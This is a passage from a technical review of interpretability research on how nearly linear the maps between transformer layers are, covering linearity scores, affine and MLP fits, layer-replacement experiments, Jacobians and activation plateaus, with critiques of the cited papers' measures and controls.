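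Minimizing squared error and minimizing KL divergence from the model's final distribution can give different maps even with unlimited data. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and two equally common contexts produce the same early activation. In one context the final log-odds for the first token are 4, which is a probability of 98 percent. In the other they are 0, or 50 percent. Least squares predicts the average log-odds, 2, which is a probability of 88 percent. The KL divergence is smallest at the average probability, 74 percent, where the log-odds are about 1.05, so the least-squares map is overconfident here.

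A map trained to match a model's predictions can have a very low R². GPT-2 normalizes the last activation before applying the output matrix, so doubling the activation's length leaves the prediction almost unchanged. But if the activations average to zero, a map that returns twice the right vector has an R² of 0. The accuracy of a tuned lens therefore measures how much of the prediction an affine map can extract from a layer, not how much of the activation the map reconstructs.

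### The linearity score

Razzhigaev and colleagues turned from predictions back to the activations, and looked only at neighbouring layers. They collect the activations of n tokens at one layer as the rows of a matrix X and the activations of the same tokens at the next layer as the rows of Y, and centre both. They then divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to get X̃ and Ỹ. The linearity score is

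1 − min over A of ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²,

where A can be any square matrix. They derived the score from Procrustes similarity, which allows only rotations and reflections.

This score is the R² of an ordinary least-squares fit. Dividing X by a number has no effect, because A can undo it. Dividing Y by its norm divides the squared error by ‖Y‖², so the minimum equals

min over B of ‖XB − Y‖² / ‖Y‖².

Because Y is centred, ‖Y‖² is n times the variance of the target, so the ratio is the FVU of the best linear map. Centring also makes that map equivalent to an affine map on the original activations.

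The formula fits and scores the matrix on the same tokens, which raises the score when there are few tokens. With 41,000 tokens and activations of 4,096 numbers each, two unrelated layers would score about 0.1 on average.

Razzhigaev and colleagues computed the score for models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, among others, and found values close to 1 for all of them, with 0.99 as the main figure. Linearity fell considerably when they instead scored the update, which is the difference between one layer's activation and the next. They attribute part of the high score to the small size of the updates, as expected from the relation between the two FVUs.

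A score of 0.99 limits the reconstruction gap on the stream to 0.01, because the linear map's FVU is 0.01 and no nonlinear map can have an FVU below 0. The same score may allow almost any gap on the update, since the affine map may explain none of a small update. The limit on the stream is also weak when one direction dominates the variance. For example, with a PC1 share of 0.97, an FVU of 0.01 is compatible with a content error of 0.33.

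Small errors can also add up over many layers. Yom Din and colleagues multiplied R² scores to rank their mixtures of real and fitted layers. By that rough rule, 47 successive fits with an R² of 0.99 would have a combined R² of about 0.62. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that a chain of seemingly linear layers can produce a nonlinear result. This can happen because the layers are not exactly linear, and the small share of variance that each linear fit leaves unexplained can make the whole chain nonlinear.

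### How training changes the score

Razzhigaev and colleagues report that linearity falls during pretraining and rises during fine-tuning, but they measured different quantities in the two cases. For pretraining, they scored the full residual stream and averaged the score over layers at successive checkpoints of openly released models. For fine-tuning, they scored the update to that stream. They call both the "main stream", which makes the results look more directly opposed than they are.

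The two scores can move in opposite directions within the same model. Suppose that early in training the update has 1 percent of the stream's variance and an R² of 0.2. The stream's FVU is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, so its linearity score is 0.992. If the update later grows to 5 percent of the variance and its R² rises to 0.6, the stream's FVU is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and its score drops to 0.98. The stream's score falls even though the update has become more linear, so the pretraining trend could come entirely from larger updates.

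The fine-tuning results cover seven models and four tasks. Three tasks involve question answering or inference, and the fourth is reward modelling, in which a model learns to score answers by human preference. The update's linearity rose in all 28 combinations, but the size of the rise depended so much on the model and the task that it is hard to name a typical effect. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, linearity rose by 0.38 in OPT-1.3B and by 0.02 in GPT-2 Large. The smallest rise was 0.004, for GPT-2 on a small inference task, with a reported spread of 0.003.

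Razzhigaev and colleagues also deliberately changed linearity by training models of 150 million and 650 million parameters with an extra penalty on the angle between a token's activations in successive layers. The penalty pushes these activations to be more similar, but it made the updates between layers less linear. The larger model's average on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 43.3 to 46.1, and the smaller model's from 41.1 to 42.8.

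They hypothesize that the model compensates for the lost variety between layers with more nonlinear processing. Another possibility is that training removes a rotation that a layer applies to every activation, because it incurs the penalty on every token and may be of little use. A matrix can predict this shared rotation, so removing it would make the remaining update less linear even if the model did no more nonlinear processing than before.

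### Errors on individual tokens

An average R² can hide very large errors on a few tokens. Razzhigaev and colleagues found long tails of such errors in some layers of OPT-1.3B. They suggested that rare features might trigger strongly nonlinear behaviour on a few tokens.

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) followed this up by scoring the nonlinearity of each token. They fit one matrix A to all tokens at a pair of neighbouring layers and define the nonlinearity of token i as the length of its error, ‖Ah(l) − h(l+1)‖. They then compared this error, averaged over layers, with a measure of how much information the token's activations contain about the preceding text. For this measure, they combined the token's activations from all layers into one vector and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. A low reconstruction loss means that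 the vector holds a lot of context.

Determiners and punctuation marks had the lowest losses, and nouns had some of the highest. Tokens with more context also tended to have smaller linear errors. The correlation between the error and the loss was positive in all 13 models, but ranged from 0.56 in Gemma-2-9B (about 31 percent of the variance) to 0.05 in Llama-3-8B (0.25 percent). The paper's abstract calls the correlation strong, which is accurate for only some of the models.

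The result suggests that missing context does not fully explain the errors. If a linear map failed mainly because attention brings in outside information, the tokens that gather the most context might be expected to have the largest errors, but the pattern is the opposite. Token frequency could also explain this pattern. Least squares minimizes the total error, so very common tokens such as determiners and commas have more influence on the fit. The error is also an absolute length, so tokens with long activations can score as highly nonlinear even when their relative error is small. A nonlinear map fitted to the same tokens would help to settle the question, but *LLM-Microscope* does not include one.

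### Layerwise novelty

A linear map's error could be mostly noise, or it could contain something the model uses. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, provide evidence that it contains something useful. They predict each layer's activation from the previous one with an affine map, subtract the prediction, and call the remainder the layerwise novelty:

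r(k) = h(k) − (h(k−1)W + b).

They fit one map per layer by ridge regression and use it for all tokens. Then they average the remainders over each sentence's tokens to get one vector per sentence.

Their theory of multilingual models assumes that a sentence and its translation share an abstract structure but differ in vocabulary and grammar. It holds that each layer in the first half of a model computes a more abstract part of this structure while keeping earlier, language-specific information for later use. That information is predictable from the previous layer, so subtracting the prediction should leave a vector that is more similar across languages.

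To test this, Doshi and colleagues used sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings and their translations. They found each sentence's nearest neighbour in one language and looked up how that neighbour ranked by distance in the other. Their measure, information imbalance, is twice the average rank divided by the number of sentences. If the neighbours rank 100th on average among 2,000 sentences, the imbalance is 0.1. It is near 0 when the neighbourhoods are identical and about 1 when they are unrelated.

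In Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, the novelty had a lower imbalance than the full activations at most layers, for both English–Romanian and English–Polish. Doshi and colleagues also tested a third model, two more language pairs and a second similarity measure, and found the same general pattern at intermediate layers. In small transformers trained on artificial languages, the novelty was more alike across languages in the first part of the network and less alike in the later part. The theory predicts this reversal because the shared structure is old information in later layers, so the subtraction removes it.

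Doshi and colleagues also tried the plain update, h(k) − h(k−1), which improved on the full activations less consistently than the novelty did. The novelty is the update minus the part that the affine map can predict, so that part seems to carry a good deal of language-specific information, at least in the layers where the novelty does better.

The remainder also contains what attention brings in from other tokens, so these results don't show that it is nonlinear. The experiment compares neighbourhoods rather than variance, so a very small remainder could produce the same result. The experiment does show that the 1 percent a linear map misses can be important even when a layer's linearity score is near 1.

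### Two views of linearity

The high scores seem to support a view that researchers already held on other grounds. The essay *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* collects circumstantial evidence: linear probes and the logit lens work fairly well, researchers can edit a model by changing a few directions, and averaging the weights of two models often gives a working model. In the comments, its author explains that the claim is that features inside the network should add and scale like vectors, not that the output is a linear function of the input. He puts the features' linearity at perhaps 90 percent but calls the number uncalibrated. The essay also raises the objection that human brains may only be able to perceive linear features, in which case researchers would miss the nonlinear ones.

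*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the architecture gives no reason to expect linearity between layers. The MLP's activation function and the normalization make a layer's output a nonlinear function of the previous layer's output, even if that function can read every token at once. Each block begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, but this does not make the whole function more linear. Evidence that the logit lens or steering works therefore has to come from experiments. The author suggests that residual connections may simply make additive behaviour easier to learn.

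The two essays conflict less than their titles suggest. One makes an empirical claim about features, and the other makes a claim about the exact form of a function. A linearity score instead measures how well a matrix approximates that function on the activations that actually occur, so it depends on the data as well as the function. For example, an affine map explains none of the variance of x² when x is spread evenly from −1 to 1, but 99.98 percent when x is spread evenly from 10 to 11.

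A commenter on the first essay proposed a more direct test of linearity, which is to double the input and see whether the output doubles. An MLP block's output m fails this test completely, because the block reads a normalized copy of the stream h, so m is practically the same for h and 2h. The updated stream, h + m, looks nearly linear by the same test. Doubling h gives 2h + m, where a linear layer would give 2h + 2m, so if m is a tenth as long as h, the result is off by about 5 percent of its length.

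The fitted maps support part of each position. A matrix can recover GPT-2's top prediction from an early layer up to 45 percent of the time, which is good evidence of approximately linear structure across dozens of layers. Copying works poorly, especially in BERT, which supports the second essay's warning that the logit lens has no built-in justification. Another commenter on the first essay suggested that the direction that best encodes a concept rotates slightly at each layer, so that after 15 layers its cosine similarity with the original direction is below 0.5. Unlike copying, a fitted matrix can account for this rotation.

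### Nonlinearity inside the MLP blocks

Researchers can measure nonlinearity without the problem of missing context by fitting a linear map from an MLP block's input to its output, because the block processes each token separately and its input fully determines its output. In *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021) trained linear maps to match the direction of each MLP block's output and scored them by cosine similarity. BERT's vectors lie in a fairly narrow cone, so even unrelated outputs have some similarity. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the average similarity of random pairs and rescaled the result, so that a raw score of 0.8 with a random-pair average of 0.5 becomes 0.6. The MLPs became less linear over the first three layers, stayed level until about layer 10, and became more linear at the end. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022)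 used variance instead and found that linear maps left 30 to 60 percent of the variance in BERT's MLP outputs unexplained.

Whipp repeated the measurement with exact affine fits for every MLP block in three models, each with 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. The table gives R² on held-out tokens, with layers numbered from 0:

| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
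| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

These figures also give the largest possible reconstruction gap at each depth. The block is a nonlinear map that computes its output exactly, so the best nonlinear FVU is 0 and the gap equals 1 − R². In GPT-2, the gap ranges from 0.004 at layer 2 to 0.78 at layer 8.

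GPT-2's blocks are least linear in the middle, while Pythia's become steadily more linear from layer 6 on, so depth alone does not predict the gap. Because the two models have the same size and activation function, Whipp concludes that training determines which blocks are nearly linear. The scores are fairly stable, with an average standard deviation of 0.024 across different held-out parts of the data.

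A high R² here can come from a few large output coordinates, as Whipp points out. Pythia's layer 3, with an R² of 0.96, is also the layer where PC1's share of the stream's variance jumps from 59 to 93 percent. The affine map may mainly be predicting the massive activations. If so, the layer that creates them does so almost linearly in the normalized input, and an MLP would improve little on the affine map there.

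Whipp's other experiment shows how much a measured gap depends on the choice of nonlinear map. He extended the exact affine fit with a term that multiplies pairs of input features, limited to 16 products. Over all 36 blocks, the median improvement in R² was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. In GPT-2's most nonlinear blocks, where the affine map leaves more than 70 percent of the variance unexplained, the extra term raised R² by at most 0.008. A researcher who used only this nonlinear map would report almost no gap in blocks where the true gap is above 0.7.

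### Affine and nonlinear maps on the same pair of layers

For whole layers, the largest possible gap between linear and nonlinear reconstruction is unknown, because a token's earlier activation does not determine its later one. Estimating the gap requires fitting both kinds of map to the same pairs of activations, and the high linearity scores are not a substitute. No published work appears to compare an affine map and an MLP in this way across depth or across the distance between layers.

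Yoo comes closest. He compared local linear maps with small MLPs on neighbouring layers, and sorted the results by size of error instead of depth. He also put each map's prediction back into the model and measured the KL divergence between the new output distribution and the original one:

| Size of error | Error, linear | Error, MLP | KL, linear | KL, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 |
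| Middle | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.0027 | 0.0019 |
| High | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |
| Overall | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.0036 | 0.0019 |

Overall, the linear maps have slightly smaller squared error, but the MLPs disturb the model's predictions only about half as much. The MLPs' mistakes must lie in directions that matter less for the output. Which method a gap favours therefore depends on whether it is based on squared error or on predictions.

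Yoo's errors are hard to reconcile with linearity scores of 0.99. The errors are relative lengths, so 0.41 corresponds to roughly 17 percent of the squared length. Some of the difference may arise because the linear maps in his main experiments have rank 64. Their outputs span at most 64 directions, so they cannot even copy an activation of 768 numbers. Yoo reports that errors are often higher at intermediate layers, but not whether the MLPs' advantage is also larger there.

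*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) fits ridge regression, an MLP and a nearest-neighbour predictor to the same data at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. This design would suit a comparison of linear and nonlinear maps between layers, but the paper uses it to predict from English to another language. Almost nothing was predictable for the residual vectors in its editing method. At the best layer for German, the best predictor explained about 3.6 percent of the variance, and for Urdu it explained less than 1 percent. In one German comparison, all three scores were about −0.01. Ridge regression and the MLP score almost the same there only because both fail, so the small gap between them is not evidence of linearity.

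Some researchers fit maps between different models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) learns an affine map from the activations of a small model to those of a larger one. It computes a steering vector in the small model by contrasting prompts that show a behaviour with prompts that show its opposite, then tests whether the mapped vector steers the large model in the same way. The map's constant would cancel in a difference between two activations, but the method adds it to the mapped vector, so the test covers the constant as well as the matrix. The paper evaluates the map by its effect on behaviour and does not compare it with an MLP.

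A comparison between models would also have to account for their widths. An affine map from 768-dimensional activations can map into a flat subspace of at most 768 dimensions in the larger model. An MLP with the same input can produce a curved surface that spans many more dimensions. If the larger model's activations spread over thousands of directions, the MLP could score better for this reason alone, even where the two models represent the same features linearly.

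## Replacing parts of the network with linear maps

A map can reconstruct a layer's output almost perfectly and still be a poor substitute for the layer. FVU weights squared errors equally in all directions, but later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Suppose an activation has a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along another, and the later layers use only the second. Losing the second direction ruins the prediction even though the FVU is only 0.01, while losing the first does no harm despite an FVU of 0.99.

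Replacement experiments test for this directly by running the model with the substitute in place of the original part and recording how much the loss rises. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 47 corresponds to an even choice among 47 tokens. At any starting level, a rise of 0.02 in loss raises perplexity by about 2 percent, and a rise of 0.69 doubles it.

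The two kinds of score can differ enormously. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, kept only the leading principal components of GPT-2's residual stream at layers 3 to 8:

| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 | 0 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.1 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.4 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.3 |

Massive activations probably explain part of this. Two components hold 90 percent of the variance after layer 3, so the smallest version, which loses 5 percent of the variance, loses about half of the remaining 10 percent. But the 256-component version loses only about 1 percent of that remainder, and its perplexity still triples.

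Salfati also added noise along each of the 768 components, 1 percent as long as the activation, and found that the predictions changed about equally for all of them. He defines a direction's importance as its variance times this sensitivity. If sensitivity is uniform, importance is just as concentrated as variance, so his conclusion that importance is spread broadly doesn't follow. The effect of such small noise may also be a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed.

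### Replacing attention, normalization and whole layers

Yom Din and colleagues separately replaced attention, the MLPs and normalization with linear maps in a 24-layer GPT-2. For attention, they fitted a matrix for each layer that predicts a token's attention output from that token's own normalized activation. They used these matrices in every layer from a chosen depth to the end, so no information passed between tokens after that depth. They did the same for the MLPs and normalization. In each case, they counted how often the resulting top token matched the full model's.

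From about layer 7, all three substitutions worked better than a single matrix that skips the remaining layers. Replacing attention did the least harm. Yom Din and colleagues suggest that the early layers have usually gathered most of the context by then. They also suspect that linear replacements for the MLPs and normalization distort the inputs of later attention blocks. If so, the ranking doesn't show which component is most linear in itself.

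In another test, they let the model stop at any layer where the mapped prediction was confident enough. With a target of 95 percent agreement, the model skipped an average of 3.3 of its 24 layers, compared with 1.4 when they read the prediction from an unmapped activation.

Razzhigaev and colleagues removed whole layers, starting with the most linear. They also tried replacing each removed layer with a fitted linear map, and then training these maps further to imitate the removed layers' activations (distillation). Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose less with the distilled maps than with removal alone. They report that a model can lose a few layers this way without much damage, but they show the results mostly as curves.

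Removing a layer with a high linearity score may do little harm simply because the layer's update is small. Showing that a linear map is useful therefore requires comparing it with deletion. Salfati makes this comparison for the last layer of Mistral 7B, and gives the model's original perplexity as 11.3. Replacing the entire layer, which has 218 million parameters, with one linear map of 6.3 million parameters raised perplexity by 1.71. Deleting only the layer's MLP raised it by 3.05, and replacing that MLP's output with its average raised it by 4.51. The linear map evidently carries information about individual tokens that the model's predictions depend on.

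The same method failed when it was used to replace several layers in a row. After five replacements, perplexity had risen by 151, and the R² of the linear fit had dropped from 0.94 to 0.60. Each substitute adds error to the residual stream and changes the next layer's inputs, so a fit made on the original model's activations no longer applies.

Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, had more success by replacing several layers with a single matrix. They remove a run of layers whose input and output point in similar directions. They then fit a matrix that transforms the output of the last MLP before the gap, so that the residual stream comes close to the value it originally had after the removed layers. The MLP already ends in a matrix multiplication, so the two matrices merge into one and the model needs no extra parameters.

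Removing a quarter of Llama-2-7B without retraining lowered its average accuracy on ten benchmarks from 45.3 to 41.9 percent. Shopkhoev and colleagues describe this as keeping 92.5 percent of the performance, which makes the method look better than it is because guessing also scores above zero. On one three-way inference task, the original and shortened models both score 33.0 percent, about what guessing would give. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a passage, accuracy fell from 71.3 to 59.4 percent.

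The 92.5 percent came from a matrix fitted for cosine similarity. A least-squares matrix kept 89.9 percent, so minimizing squared error did not produce the best substitute. However, about half of the difference comes from a single test of Chinese idioms.

### A fixed matrix for each MLP

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, measured the cost of linearity one MLP at a time, in six models. He fitted an affine map from each MLP's normalized input to its output, using ridge regression on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. He then ran the model with that one MLP replaced. The table shows the rise in perplexity for the cheapest and the most expensive layer, numbered from 0:

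| Model | Parameters | Layers tested | Cheapest | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345M | 23 of 24 | 1.6% (layer 8) | 12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 36 of 36 | 0.4% (layer 5) | 3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 162M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% (layer 5) | 118% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 405M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% (layer 12) | 29% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% (layer 6) | 32% (layer 2) |
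| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% (layer 10) | 513% (layer 0) |

Balogh writes that every model has middle layers whose replacement lowers performance by less than 4 percent, but his figures for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B contradict this. He tested only a few layers of those two models, so the drop may be below 4 percent for others. In Pythia-2.8B, the drop is large near both ends of the network and below 4 percent for each of layers 7 to 15. In GPT-2 Large, the drop is small for every layer, and only 1.8 percent for the first.

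This degradation does not follow the R² scores that Whipp measured for the same kind of map. In Pythia-160M, replacing the MLP in layer 5 degrades performance by 8.6 percent, the least of the five layers that Balogh tested, although its R² is only 0.74. The last MLP is the most linear, with an R² of 0.99, yet replacing it degrades performance at least as much. The first MLP has an R² of 0.92, and replacing it degrades performance by 17 percent. Replacing the MLP in layer 2 does the most harm. Its R² is 0.66, and PC1's share of the variance also rises steeply at that layer. Perhaps the affine map there fails to produce the massive activations that later layers depend on.

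Balogh attributes the contrast between the two families to their design. In GPT-2, attention runs first and the MLP processes the result. In Pythia, both receive the same input, so the MLP may have to do more of the nonlinear computation. This is plausible, but the two families also encode token positions differently and were trained on different text, so a comparison of six models from two families can't isolate the cause.

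Balogh also does not compare replacing an MLP with a matrix to deleting the MLP. If the replacement barely hurts performance, the MLP could be nearly linear, or the model could perform almost as well without it.

### When the nonlinearity is needed

Replacing an MLP with a linear map raises the loss much more on some tokens than on others. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median rise is 0.003, but for one token in twenty it is 0.45 or more. Balogh therefore trained a gate that chooses between the linear map and the full MLP for each token. The simplest gate is a logistic classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the MLP's input, adds a constant, and chooses the linear map if the result is positive. For GPT-2 Medium, it has 1,025 parameters per layer. To train it, Balogh measured the loss with and without the replacement at tens of thousands of positions and labelled the half with the smaller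 rises as suitable for the linear map.

In GPT-2 Medium, the best gates sent about 40 percent of tokens through the matrix and raised perplexity by less than 1 percent per layer. Gates with more parameters were not consistently better. Perplexity fell at four of 23 layers, by at most 0.10 percent, and it also fell at 11 of 36 layers in GPT-2 Large and at one in Pythia-2.8B. Balogh concludes that the full MLP overfits at these layers. But differences of a tenth of a percent could easily be due to chance, because he chose the best of four gates for each layer and tested on 12,000 tokens, with single-token changes as large as 0.45.

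The gates are poor at identifying which tokens need the MLP. Given one token that needs it and one that doesn't, a gate ranks them correctly 54 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Gating still works because most tokens lose almost nothing when a linear map replaces the MLP, so most mistakes do little harm.

Balogh first thought the gates had learned to separate grammatical words such as "the" from words with more content, because the gates' outputs correlated with this distinction. Several tests gave evidence against this. Thirteen features of the token and its position, including word class and frequency, explained at most 1.3 percent of the variation in the effect of replacing the MLP with the matrix. Of the 221 tokens that needed the MLP on average in one set of Wikipedia articles, 149 occurred often enough in other Wikipedia articles to check. Only 47 of these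 still needed it, and for 40 the matrix did better than the MLP. The correlation between the effects in the two sets of articles was 0.04, and on fiction it was −0.06.

Token identity is useless as a practical rule for deciding when to skip an MLP. The near-zero correlations may still understate a weak effect, because some averages rest on as few as ten occurrences. Balogh also selected the tokens because replacing the MLP had seemed especially harmful for them, and such high measurements tend to fall when repeated.

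His further claim that context determines the need for nonlinearity has less support. He split each MLP input into the token's embedding and everything attention and earlier layers had added, and trained a gate on each part. At the last layer, the context gate ranked 60.5 percent of pairs correctly and the embedding gate 56.7 percent. At layer 12, they scored 57.5 and 56.8 percent, so the two parts were almost equally uninformative.

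### The fine-tuning controls

Replacing many layers at once can raise perplexity far more than the small increases from replacing single layers would suggest. When Balogh replaced twelve middle MLPs of GPT-2 Medium together, perplexity rose by 246 percent. Twelve separate increases of 2.5 percent would compound to only 34 percent.

He got much better results by replacing the MLPs one at a time, from the centre outwards, and briefly training the rest of the model after each step. With up to four replaced, perplexity was lower than the original model's. With five it was the same, and with twelve it was 72 percent higher. But he didn't give the original model the same training on Wikipedia text, so the improvement could come from the training alone.

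A larger experiment on layers 10 to 13 includes the missing control. All changes are relative to the original model on Wikipedia text:

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Four fixed matrices, no training | +17.9% |
| Four fixed matrices, 2,000 training steps | −10.2% |
| Four fixed matrices, trained further | −13.5% |
| Original MLPs, ordinary fine-tuning | −14.8% |
| Matrices and MLPs mixed by trained gates | −17.3% |

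The model with fixed matrices does worse than the ordinary fine-tuned model, which keeps all its MLPs. This contradicts Balogh's claim that the nonlinear MLPs at these layers were harmful. The result instead supports the conclusion that training can make up for most of the loss when four of 24 MLPs become linear.

Only the gated version beats ordinary fine-tuning, by about 3 percent. It keeps the nonlinear MLPs alongside the matrices and mixes the two with 262,000 trained gate parameters, so the gain may come from the additional path through each layer. A second control that uses a nonlinear addition of the same size could test this.

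The gains also disappear on other text. On LAMBADA, a set of passages from fiction, perplexity with the four fixed matrices was 38.6 percent higher than the original model's after 2,000 training steps. It was already 36.7 percent higher before training began, so the matrices, which Balogh fitted to Wikipedia activations, are a more likely cause than the training on Wikipedia, which he blames.

### A different matrix for every input

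All these experiments use the same matrix for every token. If the matrix may change with the input, a linear map can reproduce the output of an entire language model exactly.

A neuron with the Swish activation function multiplies its input x by a gate, sigmoid(x). For x = 2, the gate is 0.88 and the output is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. Freezing the gate at 0.88 turns the neuron into the linear map x → 0.88x, which still gives 1.76 at x = 2. At x = −1, however, the frozen map gives −0.88, while the original neuron has a gate of 0.27 and outputs −0.27.

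Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applies this idea to every nonlinear step in a transformer. Attention multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input, so with frozen weights it is a fixed weighted sum. With a frozen root mean square, RMSNorm only rescales. If the model's matrix multiplications add no constants, the whole computation becomes a sum of matrix products:

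output = A₁(x)x₁ + … + Aₖ(x)xₖ.

Here x₁ to xₖ are the embeddings of the k input tokens, and each matrix depends on the whole input x. With one token, this is A(x)x.

Golden reports that these matrices reproduce the output of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. An earlier version of *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reported an error of about 10⁻⁶. Rounding at different levels of numerical precision would produce errors of these sizes.

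A matrix that is exact for one input may not work for others. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x exactly to y, whatever function produced y. With x = 2 and y = 1.76, this formula gives 0.88, the same value as the frozen gate. Golden recomputes the matrices for every input and says that they would be very different even for nearby inputs.

Golden's matrices are still more informative than an arbitrary exact map, because they come from the model's own operations. They show how each token contributes to the output when the gates and attention weights are held fixed. They leave out the nonlinear part of the computation, which is how the gates and weights depend on the tokens.

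In a small pilot, Golden computed a matrix at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", then applied it to unrelated prompts and mixed its output into the model's activations. The model continued a sentence about visiting Arizona with a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. This may be weak evidence that the matrix is valid for other inputs. Golden finds that his matrices have very low rank, often with one dominant output direction, and such a matrix produces output in nearly the same direction for any input.

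### Jacobians and depth

The ordinary Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, is another local linear map. It predicts how the output changes when the input changes slightly. For the Swish neuron at x = 2, the derivative is 1.09 rather than the frozen map's 0.88, because a change in x also changes the gate, which the frozen map holds fixed. However, multiplying the Jacobian by the input does not give the output. Here the product is 1.09 × 2 = 2.18, while the neuron's output is 1.76.

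A Jacobian remains accurate farther from its starting point in some layers and directions than in others. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) tested 46 randomly chosen Jacobians by shifting a layer's input by a multiple of a reference vector. For shifts of up to a tenth of that vector, the error was about 5 percent.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B for 1,000 pieces of Wikipedia text. For each layer, they measured the overlap between the input directions it amplifies most and the output directions it maps them to. An overlap of 1 means the layer mainly stretches these directions, while unrelated directions would give about 0.016. In Llama, the overlap rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29.

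Later layers therefore seem to act more simply, but mostly because they copy their input. A layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix, which comes from the residual connection, plus the Jacobian of the update. With the identity removed, the overlap stays below about 0.20 at every depth. The size of the update's Jacobian relative to the layer's full Jacobian falls from 0.96 to 0.52 with depth.

These results don't measure linearity itself, because a linear layer can have any Jacobian, as long as it is the same for every input. Fernando and Guitchounts had 1,000 Jacobians per layer and could have used them to test directly how much they vary, but their depth profiles mainly describe the average matrix or summaries such as the ratio of strongest to weakest amplification. They also ran each layer on one token at a time, which removes the influence of other tokens.

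*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that an average of Jacobians can be misleading because it may resemble none of the matrices averaged. If a layer rotates half of its inputs by 90 degrees one way and half by 90 degrees the other way, the average Jacobian is the zero matrix, even though the layer never shortens any input. This warning also applies to the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading predictions from middle layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains that the lens uses one Jacobian averaged over many inputs, whereas each of Golden's matrices is specific to one input.

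Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to follow a small change through the whole model. They counted the directions that the product transmits, weighting each by its strength. This effective count is 436 out of 4,096 for Llama's last layer alone, but less than seven for all 32 layers together. For the whole OLMo model, the count falls from about 326 before training to 42 after.

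They conclude that only about seven directions survive from Llama's input to its output. So a few directions dominate, but weaker ones can still reach the output and affect a prediction. Salfati's results for GPT-2 suggest that they do, since dropping directions with 0.1% of the variance tripled the perplexity.

### Activation plateaus

Researchers can also test linearity over longer distances by moving an activation gradually from its value on one input to its value on another. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) does this with the activations A and B of two prompts, taken at the last token after the first layer. It replaces A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, runs the remaining layers each time, and measures how far the output has moved from the output for A.

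If the remaining layers were linear, this distance would grow in proportion to α. For some pairs of prompts, it nearly does. For others, the output barely changes at first, then shifts abruptly to close to the output for B, and barely changes after that. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus.

In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus become flatter and the jump sharper as the altered activation passes through more layers. The plateaus come from the MLPs. They vanish when every MLP's output is fixed at its average over the path, but fixing the attention outputs has little effect. Normalization does not seem to be necessary, because a version of the model with a linear operation in place of LayerNorm has nearly the same plateaus. The MLPs' Jacobians are largest at the jump.

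Plateaus could help explain why replacing an MLP with a linear map barely affects the predictions for most tokens but makes a few much worse. An error that leaves an activation on its plateau would hardly change the prediction, while an error of the same size near a jump could change it completely. No one appears to have tested this by checking whether predictions worsen most for tokens whose activations are near a jump.

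Plateaus are compatible with good linear fits between layers because the fits use activations from real text, and most points on the path between A and B don't correspond to any real text. For example, the function tanh(10x) is almost exactly −1 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1, with a steep jump between them. If the data contain only those two inputs, the line y = x fits almost perfectly, even though the function's slope at both points is close to zero. In the same way, a fitted matrix can be accurate on real activations while the Jacobian at any one of them predicts almost no change.

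## Flat and curved compression at a single layer

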